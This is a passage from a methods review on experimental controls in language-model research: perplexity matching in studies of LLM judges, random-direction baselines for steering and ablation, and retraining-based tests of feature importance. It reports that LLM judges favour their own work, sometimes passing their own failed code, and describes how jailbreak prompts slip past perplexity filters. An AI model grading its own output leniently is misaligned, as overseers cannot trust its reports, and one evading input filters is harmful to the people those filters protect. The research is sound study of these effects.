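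In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) argued that models favor their own text because they recognize it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare pairs of news summaries, one of which the model doing the comparison had written. All three tended to prefer their own, and GPT-4 could pick out its own summary 73.5% of the time. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles raised their recognition accuracy above 90%, and their preference for their own summaries increased roughly linearly with that accuracy.

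Some of this relationship may come from the judges' sensitivity to the order of the summaries. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 reversed 89% of its choices when the two summaries swapped places, and GPT-3.5 reversed 58%. Panickssery and colleagues averaged over both orders, which puts a judge that often reverses its choices near 0.5 on both recognition and preference. Fine-tuning made the judges more confident, which alone could have moved both scores away from 0.5. Greater confidence doesn't explain why the two scores tended to move in the same direction, so that tendency is better evidence of a link. But none of these comparisons held perplexity fixed.

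*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) compared answers at similar perplexity, using conversations in which people had chosen between answers from two models. GPT-4 showed the strongest bias, agreeing with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer but only 42.5% when they preferred the other model's. That gap may exaggerate the bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs, so the remaining pairs probably include many in which the answers were about equally good, and even an impartial judge would often disagree with people on those.

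To test the role of perplexity, Wataoka and colleagues subtracted one answer's perplexity from the other's and sorted the pairs into bins by the result. For four of the six open models used as judges, the model's own answers won about as often as other models' answers in the same bin. They conclude that judges favour familiar text regardless of who wrote it.

The test excludes GPT-4, the model with the strongest bias, because its perplexity values were not available. The bins also mix unlike pairs, because they group pairs by the difference in perplexity. A difference of 10 is a doubling if perplexity goes from 10 to 20, but a rise of only 10% if it goes from 100 to 110. Using the ratio of the two perplexities would avoid this.

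Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested twelve newer judges, partly on tasks where a program can check the answer. They looked at answers that had failed a requirement and counted how often a judge wrongly passed them:

ratio = (wrong passes on the judge's own failures) / (wrong passes on unrelated models' failures)

with both quantities as rates. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, GPT-5 wrongly passed 38.0% of its own failures and 1.9% of other models' failures, a ratio of about 20.

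For nine judges with open weights, they also sorted all the answers by perplexity under each judge. These ratios are for the quarter of answers with the lowest perplexity.

| Benchmark | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1.48 | 1.10 to 2.61 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 1.03 | 1.01 to 1.06 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.94 | 0.89 to 1.03 |

Pombal and colleagues conclude that controlling for perplexity doesn't eliminate self-preference. The programming result supports this, but the effect on HealthBench is tiny and there is none on IFEval. The matching is also loose, because each bin holds a quarter of all answers. With twelve models answering, a judge's own answers make up about a twelfth of the total, so they can fill only about a third of the lowest-perplexity quarter, and they may still be the most probable answers within it. Too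 few of the judges' own answers fall in the other quarters to settle the question. On LiveCodeBench, for example, the ratio in the third quarter was 17.63, with an interval from 0 to 44.17.

The results differed more clearly by whether the judge recognized its own answers. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for answers the judge correctly identified as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't. The corresponding ratios were 1.01 and 0.78 on HealthBench, and 1.16 and 1.09 on IFEval.

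Some of these errors may not need either explanation. A model that misunderstands a problem while writing a program may misunderstand it in the same way while grading, and so pass its own mistake. A strong model's failures can also be hard to spot, so Pombal and colleagues compared answers that judges found about equally hard to grade. In one bin of fairly hard programming answers, the ratio for the open model GPT-oss-120B fell from 5.97 to 1.13, while GPT-5's was still 13.74. But GPT-oss-120B's ratio was 8.36 in a harder bin of only 29 answers, so difficulty doesn't consistently explain its bias. Matching answers on difficulty also wouldn't remove errors that occur because a model misunderstands the problem both when writing and when grading.

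### Keeping the text and changing the author

Perplexity can't explain a difference between two ratings of the same text. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore changed only the stated author of each text. Each of ten models selected 20 story ideas from a fixed list of 200 sentences, and all ten then rated the selections on a seven-point scale.

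Without labels, some judges rated their own selections higher and others rated them lower. Kimi K2.6 gave its own an extra 1.09 points, but most other judges also rated them highly. To account for this, Chae and colleagues fitted a regression with separate terms for each judge's severity, each selector's quality and each individual selection. The remaining self-preference was 0.18 points with all ten judges and 0.003 after they excluded two that gave nearly everything the same scores. In a model that let the effect vary by judge, the average preference was not significant, but the effect differed greatly between judges, so some may still favour their own selections.

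For the labelled test, the researchers paired selections that a judge had scored within 0.25 points of each other overall and within 1 point on each criterion. They then told the judge that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of another language model, regardless of who had made it. The "own" label raised scores by an average of 0.43 points. The true source made a difference of only 0.02 points, as expected if the pairing had worked. In a second test, which scored research proposals on a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

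Panickssery and colleagues also swapped the labels on summaries. On one dataset, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred the summary labelled as their own, but the swap had no clear effect on the other dataset or for Llama 2.

These experiments show that stated authorship can change a rating, but not that judges recognise their own unlabelled text and rate it higher for that reason. Chae and colleagues argue that their unlabelled results count against the familiarity explanation, because a judge's own selections should be the most familiar to it. But every model chose from the same written sentences, which removes most differences in how probable the wording is. If judges favour probable wording, self-preference should shrink in this setting.

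### Matching statistics of the activations

Researchers can also match the activations themselves. This matters when the texts look alike but the model may process them with different confidence. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) did this in *Fresh in Memory* for a probe that detects when a model learned something.

In one study, researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on facts about one set of people and then on facts about another, replacing the names with random aliases. The test questions all used the same template, and the aliases all had the same number of tokens, so little in the text could reveal the training stage. In a version with six stages, probes distinguished people from the first and last stages with over 90% accuracy, even for people who weren't in the probe's training data. Accuracy was 50% when the probe's labels were shuffled, when the model hadn't been fine-tuned,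 or when it had learned all the facts in mixed order.

A probe could still be detecting a side effect of recent training, such as larger activations or more confident predictions. To check, the researchers used the two-stage model and measured six statistics of each activation: its length, its largest entry, and four summaries of how its entries are distributed. They divided each statistic's range into intervals, forming a six-dimensional grid, and kept equal numbers of early and late examples in every cell. This matches combinations of values as well as each statistic separately. They then trained probes on the balanced data and compared them with probes trained on a random sample of the same size.

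Balancing lowered accuracy more than random sampling did at only two of the last ten token positions. Balancing seven statistics of the model's output scores in a separate run, including the entropy of its next-token predictions, affected the same two positions more strongly. Matching on the confidence and variety of sampled continuations lowered accuracy by several percentage points at most positions, but the probes remained well above chance.

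Joint matching can discard many examples. With 15 intervals for each of six statistics, the grid has 15⁶, or about 11.4 million, cells for roughly 12,800 training examples. Many cells will be empty because the statistics are related, but an example with no counterpart in its cell still drops out. Wider intervals keep more data but make the matching less precise. The researchers also balanced the activation statistics and the output statistics separately, so a difference in how the two sets combine could have remained.

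The result rules out several simple explanations, but it doesn't establish that the probe detects time. Training one stage for 15 passes instead of five moved its activations further in the "recent" direction. The direction separating familiar people from people the model had never seen also ordered the training stages. The probe may instead be detecting how strongly the model learned about someone, which recent training would increase.

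### Filtering improbable prompts

Perplexity can also serve as a filter that blocks gibberish prompts before they reach a model. The main practical problem is false alarms. Suppose 100 of every million prompts are gibberish attacks, and a filter catches all of them but also flags 1% of ordinary prompts. It will flag about 10,000 ordinary prompts, so only about 1% of the prompts it flags will be attacks. People who make many typos are likely to be among those wrongly blocked.

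A short piece of gibberish can also go unnoticed in a long prompt. Based on the averages that Cherepanova and Zou measured for Llama-2-7B, 200 ordinary tokens followed by 20 gibberish ones would have an average negative log-probability of about 4.8, compared with 4.1 for ordinary text alone. Checking short stretches separately would make the gibberish stand out, but it would do the same to a surname or a product code in an innocent message. Attacks written in fluent language pass both kinds of filter.

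### What equal perplexity leaves unmatched

Two texts can have the same perplexity and still differ in ways a probe could detect. Suppose one text has ten tokens, each with probability 1/8, and another has nine tokens with probability 1/4 and one with probability 1/4,096. Both have a perplexity of 8, but the second contains a very surprising token, and a probe that reads that token's activation may respond to it.

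The problem gets worse with length. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, studied models that copy strings of zeros and ones. They proved that if a model of a common type can confidently copy ever longer beginnings of some endless string, then at every sufficiently large length there is another string that it copies wrongly. Its log-perplexity on that string can be almost as low as its confidence on the first string allows:

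log-perplexity < −log(1 − γ) + ε

where 1 − γ is the model's minimum confidence in each correct bit of the first string, and ε can be as small as one likes if the strings are long enough. In tests with Gemma 3 4B, they compared strings of zeros with strings of zeros that ended in a one. As the strings grew, their perplexities generally converged, while the model's chance of correctly copying the second kind collapsed. Veličković and colleagues were concerned with choosing between models, but the same averaging affects matched texts. Researchers can reduce the problem by also matching the least probable token in each text, or the tokens whose activations the probe reads.

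Perplexity also depends on the model and on how it splits text into tokens. If a model gives a rare name a probability of 1/8,192 as a single token, the name's perplexity is 8,192. If another model splits it into four tokens with probabilities of 1/1,024, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/2, the whole name is equally improbable, but its perplexity is only about 9.5. Texts matched under one model may therefore be mismatched under another, so it makes sense to match them under the model whose activations the probe reads. Perplexity also depends on the text that comes before. Wataoka and colleagues measured the perplexity of each answer given the user's question, and the same answer could have a much higher perplexity on its own.

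Some groups can't be matched because their perplexities hardly overlap, as in the upper quarters of the LiveCodeBench results. Pairing and binning make this visible, since few pairs remain or some bins are nearly empty, but a regression will still produce an estimate by extending its curve into a region with no data. Even when the perplexities partly overlap, the matched texts may be unusual for their groups, so the result may not apply to the rest.

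Matching can also remove part of the concept being probed. A model that has learned the capital of France should assign a low probability to "The capital of France is Rome" because it is false. Matching true and false statements on perplexity would discard many such cases and favour popular misconceptions and surprising facts. If a truth probe fails on the remaining statements, it may have relied on probability, or it may detect truth only where the model has learned the answer. Matching causes the same problem for judges, since a clear, well-written answer may be both better and more probable. Matching is easier to defend for harm, because a fluent request for bomb-making instructions is no less harmful than a garbled one.

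## Random directions in activation space

Steering and ablation change a model's activations directly, so matching the input texts isn't enough to control for unusual activations. A steering vector may change behaviour because of the concept it represents, or because almost any vector of that length would disturb the model. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher can replace the vector with a random one of the same length, keep everything else the same and check whether the effect remains.

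### A random vector of the same length

To make a norm-matched random direction, draw a number from a standard normal distribution for each dimension of the activation. This gives a vector g. Then rescale g to the length of the vector under study, v:

r = ‖v‖ g / ‖g‖

The researcher adds the random vector r at the same layer, token positions and strength as the steering vector v. r is isotropic, meaning it is equally likely to point in any direction. It must be the same length as v because longer vectors usually have larger effects. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026), vectors from some sets of questions steered a model more strongly than vectors from others, and matching their lengths removed much of the difference.

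A random direction has almost no overlap with a concept's direction. If we rotate a 4,096-dimensional space so that one of two random unit vectors lies along the first axis, their cosine is the first coordinate of the other vector. The squares of that vector's 4,096 coordinates sum to 1 and are equal on average, so the squared cosine averages 1/4,096 and the cosine has a typical size of 1/64, or about 0.016. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses this lack of overlap to test whether an effect depends on a language direction or would follow from any disturbance of the same size.

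Random directions can have sizeable effects. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026), subtracting a concept's vector lowered a judge's rating of how much a text was about that concept by 0.18. Subtracting a random direction lowered it by 0.11, so more than half of the apparent effect didn't depend on the concept.

### Why this control can be too easy to beat

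Activations vary much more along some axes than others. Suppose 10 of 1,000 axes account for 90% of the variance. A uniformly random direction spreads its squared length about evenly over all the axes, so only about 1% falls on those ten. A steering vector is a difference between real activations, so it probably has far more of its length there. If later layers respond mainly to these ten axes, the steering vector will have a larger effect than the random one, whatever concept it came from.

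A covariance-matched random direction removes this advantage by varying along the same axes as real activations, which puts about 90% of its squared length on the ten main axes. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, give a simple recipe. Collect n activations, subtract their mean from each to get h₁, …, hₙ, and compute

r = (1/√(n − 1)) Σ εᵢ hᵢ

where each εᵢ is a random number from a standard normal distribution. The result can then be rescaled to the required length.

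Real activations can be even more lopsided than in the example. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a vision model in which one axis held 96% of the variance.

An isotropic direction is also more unusual than a covariance-matched one by Mahalanobis distance. If the total variance in the example is 100, a typical activation lies 10 units from the mean. Moving 10 units from the mean in a covariance-matched direction gives a Mahalanobis distance of about 32, the same as for a typical activation. Moving 10 units in an isotropic direction gives about 99, because nearly all of the movement is along axes where activations hardly vary. Yet isotropic directions change GPT-2's output less, so a larger Mahalanobis distance doesn't guarantee a larger effect.

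### Sensitive directions in GPT-2

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, looked for directions that GPT-2 is especially sensitive to. They moved an activation either towards a real activation from another text or towards a random point drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. The output changed after a shorter move towards the real activation than towards the random point. They treated the difference between two real activations as a rough stand-in for a few of the model's features, so the result suggested that GPT-2 is more sensitive to features than to random directions.

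In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap with 1,000 prompts. They moved each activation toward a real or random target in steps of 0.5 units and recorded where the final layer's activation changed fastest. On average, the fastest change came at step 41 for real targets and step 52 for random ones.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, pointed out a flaw in the directions themselves. Moving an activation x₀ towards a target y means adding a multiple of y − x₀, which removes part of x₀ as well as adding part of y. Directions such as autoencoder features don't necessarily remove anything, so the comparison was unfair to them. Lee and Heimersheim compared five kinds of direction, each rescaled to unit length before use:

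| Baseline | Direction |
|---|---|
| Isotropic | g |
| Covariance-matched difference | c₁ − x₀ |
| Covariance-matched mixture | c₁ − c₂ |
| Real difference | x₁ − x₀ |
| Real mixture | x₁ − x₂ |

Here g comes from a standard normal distribution, c₁ and c₂ come from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and x₁ and x₂ are real activations from other texts. The two mixtures don't contain x₀.

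They measured the effect on the next-token probabilities by the KL divergence

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where p holds the original probabilities and q the new ones. It is zero if nothing changes. The difference directions had larger effects than the mixtures, and the covariance-matched mixture had a larger effect than the isotropic direction. Real and covariance-matched mixtures had almost the same effect, so the apparent advantage of real directions nearly vanished. Heimersheim has since added a note to the original report expressing less confidence in its result.

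Subtracting x₀ can't fully explain the earlier gap, because the directions towards real and random targets both include that subtraction. The target itself may also matter. Giglemiani and colleagues' targets were about 40 units away on average, so the fastest change came about halfway to a real target and two thirds of the way to a random one. A path to a real activation ends in a state that occurs on ordinary text, and the model may switch to the output for that text around the midpoint. A mixture direction has no such endpoint, which would be consistent with the two mixtures' nearly equal results.

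### Errors and features of sparse autoencoders

The choice of baseline also affected a claim about sparse autoencoders. An earlier study found that replacing activations with their autoencoder reconstructions altered GPT-2's predictions much more than moving the activations the same distance in an isotropic direction, and researchers called the reconstruction errors pathological. When Lee and Heimersheim repeated the comparison with the two mixtures as baselines, the effects of the errors no longer looked unusually large, although how closely they matched the baselines varied considerably between layers.

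A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction should preserve what matters to the model. If its error does as much damage as a random mixture of activations, the reconstruction may still lose a lot of information. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that about half of the error vector could be predicted linearly from the original activation. A random mixture is unrelated to the activation it disturbs, so even the improved baseline doesn't match this property of the errors.

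Individual autoencoder features had seemed important because they affected the output more than isotropic random directions did. Lee and Heimersheim confirmed this larger effect, but when they compared the features with the covariance-matched mixture instead, the result depended on the type of autoencoder and how many features it used at once. Features from autoencoders that used fewer at a time had larger effects.

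*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) uses a control that more closely matches steering vectors. This random-difference direction is built in the same way as a concept's steering vector, but from randomly paired activations. The paper also rotates each activation towards a direction instead of adding a vector, which keeps the activation's length constant. Adding a perpendicular vector of the same length would make the activation 41% longer, and some of the effect could come from that increase.

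### Removing random directions

The same control works for ablation, where the researcher removes an equal number of random directions. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses grammatical information to predict words. They trained linear classifiers to detect a property, removed the directions the classifiers used, and repeated this until a new classifier could do little better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

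The table shows BERT's accuracy at predicting words that were visible in its input. It was about 94% before any removal.

| Property | Directions removed | Accuracy after random removal | Accuracy after property removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Broad parts of speech | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named entities | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
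| Starts of phrases | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| Ends of phrases | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

A probe could detect where phrases start and end with more than 80% accuracy, but removing that information did not hurt BERT's word prediction. Removing information about grammatical relations lowered word-prediction accuracy by 87 points, but removing the same number of random directions lowered it by 82. BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, so removing 738 leaves just 30.

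Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the first three tests and compared the original method with mean projection. For each class, mean projection removes one direction, which is the difference between that class's average activation and the average for all other classes.

| Method and property | Directions removed | Accuracy after random removal | Accuracy after property removal |
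|---|---|---|---|
| Original, grammatical relations | 779 | 4.7% | 8.7% |
| Original, detailed parts of speech | 765 | 4.9% | 14.6% |
| Original, broad parts of speech | 240 | 90.2% | 73.0% |
| Mean projection, grammatical relations | 41 | 94.0% | 79.5% |
| Mean projection, detailed parts of speech | 45 | 93.9% | 65.4% |
| Mean projection, broad parts of speech | 12 | 94.1% | 86.9% |

With the original method, random removal did more damage than property removal in two of the three tests. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that those two results can't show that BERT uses the property. But property removal could not have done more damage than this control, because 779 random directions span a 768-dimensional space, and removing them erases the whole activation. The classifiers' directions overlap, so removing the same number of them can leave part of the activation intact.

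Mean projection passed all three tests, with smaller losses of 7 to 29 points. LEACE, a method that provably removes everything a linear classifier could use, also passed, with losses of 4 to 23 points. With the control applied, the results still support the finding that BERT relies on these properties, but the estimated effect is smaller. Removing grammatical relations caused a loss of 87 points in the original study, 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE.

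The control for mean projection may be too easy, though. On average, 41 random directions account for only about 5% of the variance in 768 dimensions, while differences between class averages may account for much more. In the earlier example, removing ten random directions deletes about 1% of the variance, compared with 90% for the ten main axes. A stricter control would match the variance removed as well as the number of directions.

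### Steering across answer formats

A steering vector can outperform random directions and still represent something other than the intended concept. Gao and colleagues showed this with NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviour as taboo, normal or expected depending on the situation. Cooking on a boat, for example, is taboo for the engineer and expected for the chef. They built steering vectors in four models from prompts in which A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. A vector from taboo to expected might therefore represent a social judgement or just a preference for "C" over "A".

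The researchers kept each vector fixed and changed only how the model had to answer. For each test item, they measured how much more the vector favoured its target label than five norm-matched random directions did. They then divided the average difference by its standard deviation across items.

| Answer format | Answer meaning "expected" | Standardised effect |
|---|---|---|
| Original letters | C | 4.94 |
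| Reversed letters | A | 0.00 |
| Words | expected | 5.49 |
| Codewords defined in the prompt | wug | 4.71 |

The vectors would have looked successful if tested only with the original letters, but reversing the letters removed the average effect, even though the random controls were the same. The results with words and codewords suggest that the vectors contain more than a preference for a letter, but not necessarily a social judgement. A vector built from prompts with a label but no situation also raised the score for the right word, by 2.62, compared with 2.85 for the original vectors. It had little effect with codewords, so word choice doesn't explain the original vectors' effect with codewords.

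Gao and colleagues then tested all six ways of assigning the labels to the letters. For each, they measured how much the vector shifted the model toward the letter that now stood for the target, and toward the letter that had stood for it when they built the vector. Each value is the change in the log-probability margin between the target and the label the vector moves away from, minus the effect of random directions.

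| A, B and C stand for | Follows the original letter | Follows the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

Each letter stands for each label equally often across the six assignments, so a simple preference for a letter cancels out of the average in the last column, which is 1.0. Meaning cancels out of the middle column's average, which is 3.6, for the same reason. The two averages add up to almost exactly the original 4.63, so roughly a fifth of the effect followed the meaning and four fifths followed the letters.

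Each letter also had a fixed position in the list, so Gao and colleagues varied letter and position separately. The letter mattered more than the position in all four models. It also mattered more than the meaning in Llama, Mistral and Gemma, but not in Qwen. Replacing A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with numbers weakened the effect in every model.

The balance also varied by task. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the letters again mattered more on average. On Social Chemistry 101, which labels actions as good, OK or bad, the meaning mattered more, but most of the vectors for that test came from earlier layers. Depth may explain some of the difference, because on NormBank the meaning also mattered more than the letters halfway through the models, but not later.

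Varying the answer letters during construction makes a vector less dependent on them. Gao and colleagues averaged vectors built with all six letter assignments, rescaled the result to the original length, and found less dependence on letters in every model. The vectors of Panickssery and colleagues, who had warned about answer letters, still worked well when A and B were swapped, keeping 94% to 110% of their effect for hallucination and refusal.

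A vector that worked in multiple-choice tests didn't always work in open-ended answers. The refusal vector strongly shifted the models towards the refusing option but didn't make them refuse more in open-ended answers. The sycophancy vector made open-ended answers more sycophantic but didn't reliably shift the models towards the sycophantic option.

### When random directions change behaviour

Researchers have found that random directions can shift a model's safety behaviour, so their effect must be measured and not assumed to be zero.

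Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured such effects by steering three models towards saying that they didn't know the answers to factual questions. They adjusted the strength of each vector until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount, measured by KL divergence. This is a harder control than matching vectors by length, because a random direction that has little effect can be made stronger until it is as disruptive as the concept vector.

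On questions that the model had answered wrongly and was inconsistent on when asked again, the concept vector raised the share of "don't know" responses by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in the three models. A random direction raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. Any disturbance therefore made the models more likely to abandon uncertain answers, but the concept vector had a clear additional effect.

Steering with the concept vector also corrected some wrong answers on questions that the model had answered correctly in at least one other attempt, but so did steering with a random direction. The concept vector corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of these answers in the three models, and the random direction corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. Each group had only 33 to 71 questions, so the differences between the models mean little. There is no good evidence that the concept vector helped the models recall facts.

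### A ladder of controls

A researcher can start with a simple random direction and move on to controls that share more with the original vector:

| Replacement | What it shares with the original | Result expected if the concept matters |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-matched random direction | Length | Effect disappears |
| Covariance-matched random direction | Length and main axes of variation | Effect mostly disappears |
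| Vector for an unrelated concept | Length, prompt format and method of construction | Effect mostly disappears |
| Vector for the same concept from other data | Length and concept | Effect remains |

A vector for an unrelated concept can reveal problems that random directions miss. If Gao and colleagues had built a vector for an unrelated contrast with the same letters, it would probably also have favoured C over A. Several unrelated concepts are better than one, since any one of them might turn out to be related to the concept being tested.

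A further test uses two contrasting concepts. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) requires that a vector for Paris make Paris more likely relative to Tokyo, that a vector for Tokyo do the opposite, and that random directions do neither.

The last step tests whether the vector depends on quirks of the data. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* computed two vectors for the difference between correct and wrong answers, each from a different set of 80 question pairs. The sets were chosen so that the model gave higher probability to the correct answers in one and to the wrong answers in the other. The vectors pointed in opposing directions in the paper's projection, although the labels meant the same thing in both sets.

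The researcher should compare the effects of the two vectors as well as the angle between them, because vectors that serve the same purpose can point in quite different directions. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) trained steering vectors for the same task from different random starting points and found that their cosine similarity was low.

### How many random draws are enough

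A control needs more than one random direction, because results can differ greatly between draws. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) found that keeping only three random dimensions of a model's activations could preserve its full accuracy or reduce it drastically, depending on which dimensions were drawn. Testing one direction on thousands of prompts doesn't show how much results vary between directions.

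If the concept vector were no different from a random direction, it would be equally likely to take any rank among them. With n random draws, of which b have an effect at least as large, the p-value is therefore

p = (b + 1) / (n + 1)

With five random directions, the lowest possible p-value is 1/6, or about 17%. Even if the concept vector beats every random direction, reaching 5% takes at least 19 of them and reaching 1% takes at least 99.

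Showing that a concept vector's effect exceeds the 95th percentile of all random directions takes many random draws. If the effect is larger than that of every direction drawn, it exceeds the percentile whenever the largest of the n draws does, which has probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ. This probability is only 62% for 19 draws and first reaches 95% at 59. For the 99th percentile, reaching 95% takes 299 draws. If the researcher chose the best layer or strength for the concept vector, they need to do the same for each random direction.

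Gao and colleagues used five draws, too few to support a claim about percentiles from rank alone. But the standardised effect with the original letters varied only from 4.84 to 5.06 across the draws. If the effects of random directions are roughly normally distributed, a random direction would be extremely unlikely to have an effect as large as the concept vector's. Five draws are also too few to test that assumption.

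The average over draws can also hide large effects. If five random directions change a score by +2, +1, 0, −1 and −2, their average effect is zero. Subtracting that average from a concept vector's effect of +1.5 would make the whole effect look specific to the concept, although one of the random directions raised the score by more. In Gao and colleagues' study, random directions confined to the part of activation space that controls the answer letters changed the answer probabilities almost as much as the matching part of the steering vector did (a divergence of 0.091 compared with 0.103). But their average change towards the target letter was only 0.009, compared with 0.207 for that part of the steering vector, because they didn't consistently shift the answer towards that letter.

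## Ablations that create unusual activations

Comparing an ablation with ablations of random directions shows whether the choice of direction mattered, but not why the model got worse. An ablation always replaces what it removes with something else, such as a grey pixel, a row of zeros or an activation from another sentence. The model may fail because it has lost information, or because the replacement is unlike anything it was trained on.

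### Deleting pixels and retraining

This problem is familiar from image classification, where researchers rank pixels by how much they matter to a network's answer. To test a ranking, they blank out the top pixels and measure how far accuracy drops. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that the blanks themselves can cause much of this drop. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on undamaged photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but networks trained from scratch on photographs with the same damage reached 63.53%, so the damaged photographs still contained most of the information a network needs to classify them.

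Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed a test called remove-and-retrain. For each ranking method, they deleted the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trained five new networks on the altered images and compared their accuracy with that of networks trained after random deletion. A good ranking should lower accuracy more than a random one. Three common methods (raw gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) did no better than random on any of three datasets, although all three had seemed to work without retraining. Two methods that combine 15 noisy estimates, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, clearly beat the random ranking.

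*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found a similar difference between methods on a smaller image dataset. When integrated gradients or guided backpropagation was used to choose which pixels to remove, accuracy after retraining didn't drop until 70% of the pixels were gone. Four other methods did find pixels that mattered.

Hooker and colleagues also tried their test on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They deleted the features in the worst possible order, starting with the twelve uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which they count as an error of the ordinary deletion test, but with retraining it held until the deletions reached the four informative features.

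But the ordinary test was arguably right about the original model. All 16 features share a large random component, and a least-squares model can use the 12 signal-free features to subtract that component from the other four. The original model therefore relied on the signal-free features, even though the retrained model learned to do without them. Retraining shows what a new model can recover from the remaining data, which may not be what the old model used. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate a different model, but argue that a drop after retraining is still good evidence that the deleted inputs mattered to the original.

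### Deleting words

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) raise this objection in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. If a researcher removes words from a text and a trained model changes its answer, the removal clearly caused the change. Asking what the model would have answered if it had been trained on such texts is asking about a different model.

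They still consider unfamiliar text a problem, but for another reason. Suppose a researcher trains BERT to judge the sentiment of single words, then explains its judgements by replacing each word with a special mask token. The model never saw the mask token during this training, so its response to it depends largely on its random starting weights and other settings. The explanation therefore wouldn't reflect what the model had learned about sentiment, which is what people would expect it to show.

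Hase and colleagues removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words from texts in five ways and measured accuracy. Accuracy was highest when they hid the words from the model's attention or replaced them with the mask token. Filling the gaps with words proposed by a language model often gave accuracy more than 10 points lower. If accuracy measures how familiar the text is, as they assume, the filled-in text should score highest, because it should look the most natural. The new words may have changed the meaning, as when BERT replaces "great" with "bad", so accuracy here doesn't measure familiarity alone.

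Their solution is to train the model on damaged text from the start. Each training batch also includes a copy of every text with only 5% to 50% of its words left. People then use this same model, so explanations of its answers describe the model in use, not a substitute. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by an average of 0.7 points, while accuracy on damaged text rose by up to 22.9 points.

Training on damaged text also changed the explanations. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, a random search found fragments that made a standard model 1.5 points more confident in its answer than the full text did. For the model trained on damaged text, the best fragments the search found left confidence 15.4 points lower than the full text did. Some of the standard model's confidence in fragments probably arose because they were unusual input.

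A researcher who wants to study an existing language model can't use this solution, because the extra training might change the activations under study. The researcher can instead choose a replacement that is closer to what the model normally produces.

### Five replacements for one activation

Suppose a unit's activation is 9 when the subject of a sentence is singular and 11 when it is plural, and both are equally common. The standard deviation is then 1. A researcher wants to remove this information from the unit's activation for a sentence with a singular subject.

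| Replacement | New value | Does it occur on ordinary text? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | No, it is ten standard deviations from the mean |
| Mean | 10 | No, although the unit's real values are close |
| Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3 | Usually 6 to 12 | Hardly ever |
| Value from a random sentence | 9 or 11 | Yes, but half the time nothing changes |
| Value from the same sentence with a plural subject | 11 | Yes |

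Even 11 may be unusual in context, because other units still indicate a singular subject. Two ordinary values can form an unusual combination, as in the example of the disc.

The last replacement requires a second prompt that differs in one relevant detail. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this approach with noise. In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and on a corrupted version. They then run the corrupted version again, but restore one component's activation from the clean run. If the answer "Paris" returns, that component probably carries relevant information. The usual measure is

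effect = (D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_clean − D_corrupted)

where D is the logit difference, the score the model gives the right answer minus the score it gives a particular wrong one. An effect of 1 means full recovery.

Zhang and Nanda corrupted prompts either by adding strong Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the key tokens or by replacing those tokens with the same number of tokens of the same kind, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". Unlike a nearest-neighbour swap, which tries to preserve meaning, this replacement deliberately changes one fact while keeping the prompt ordinary.

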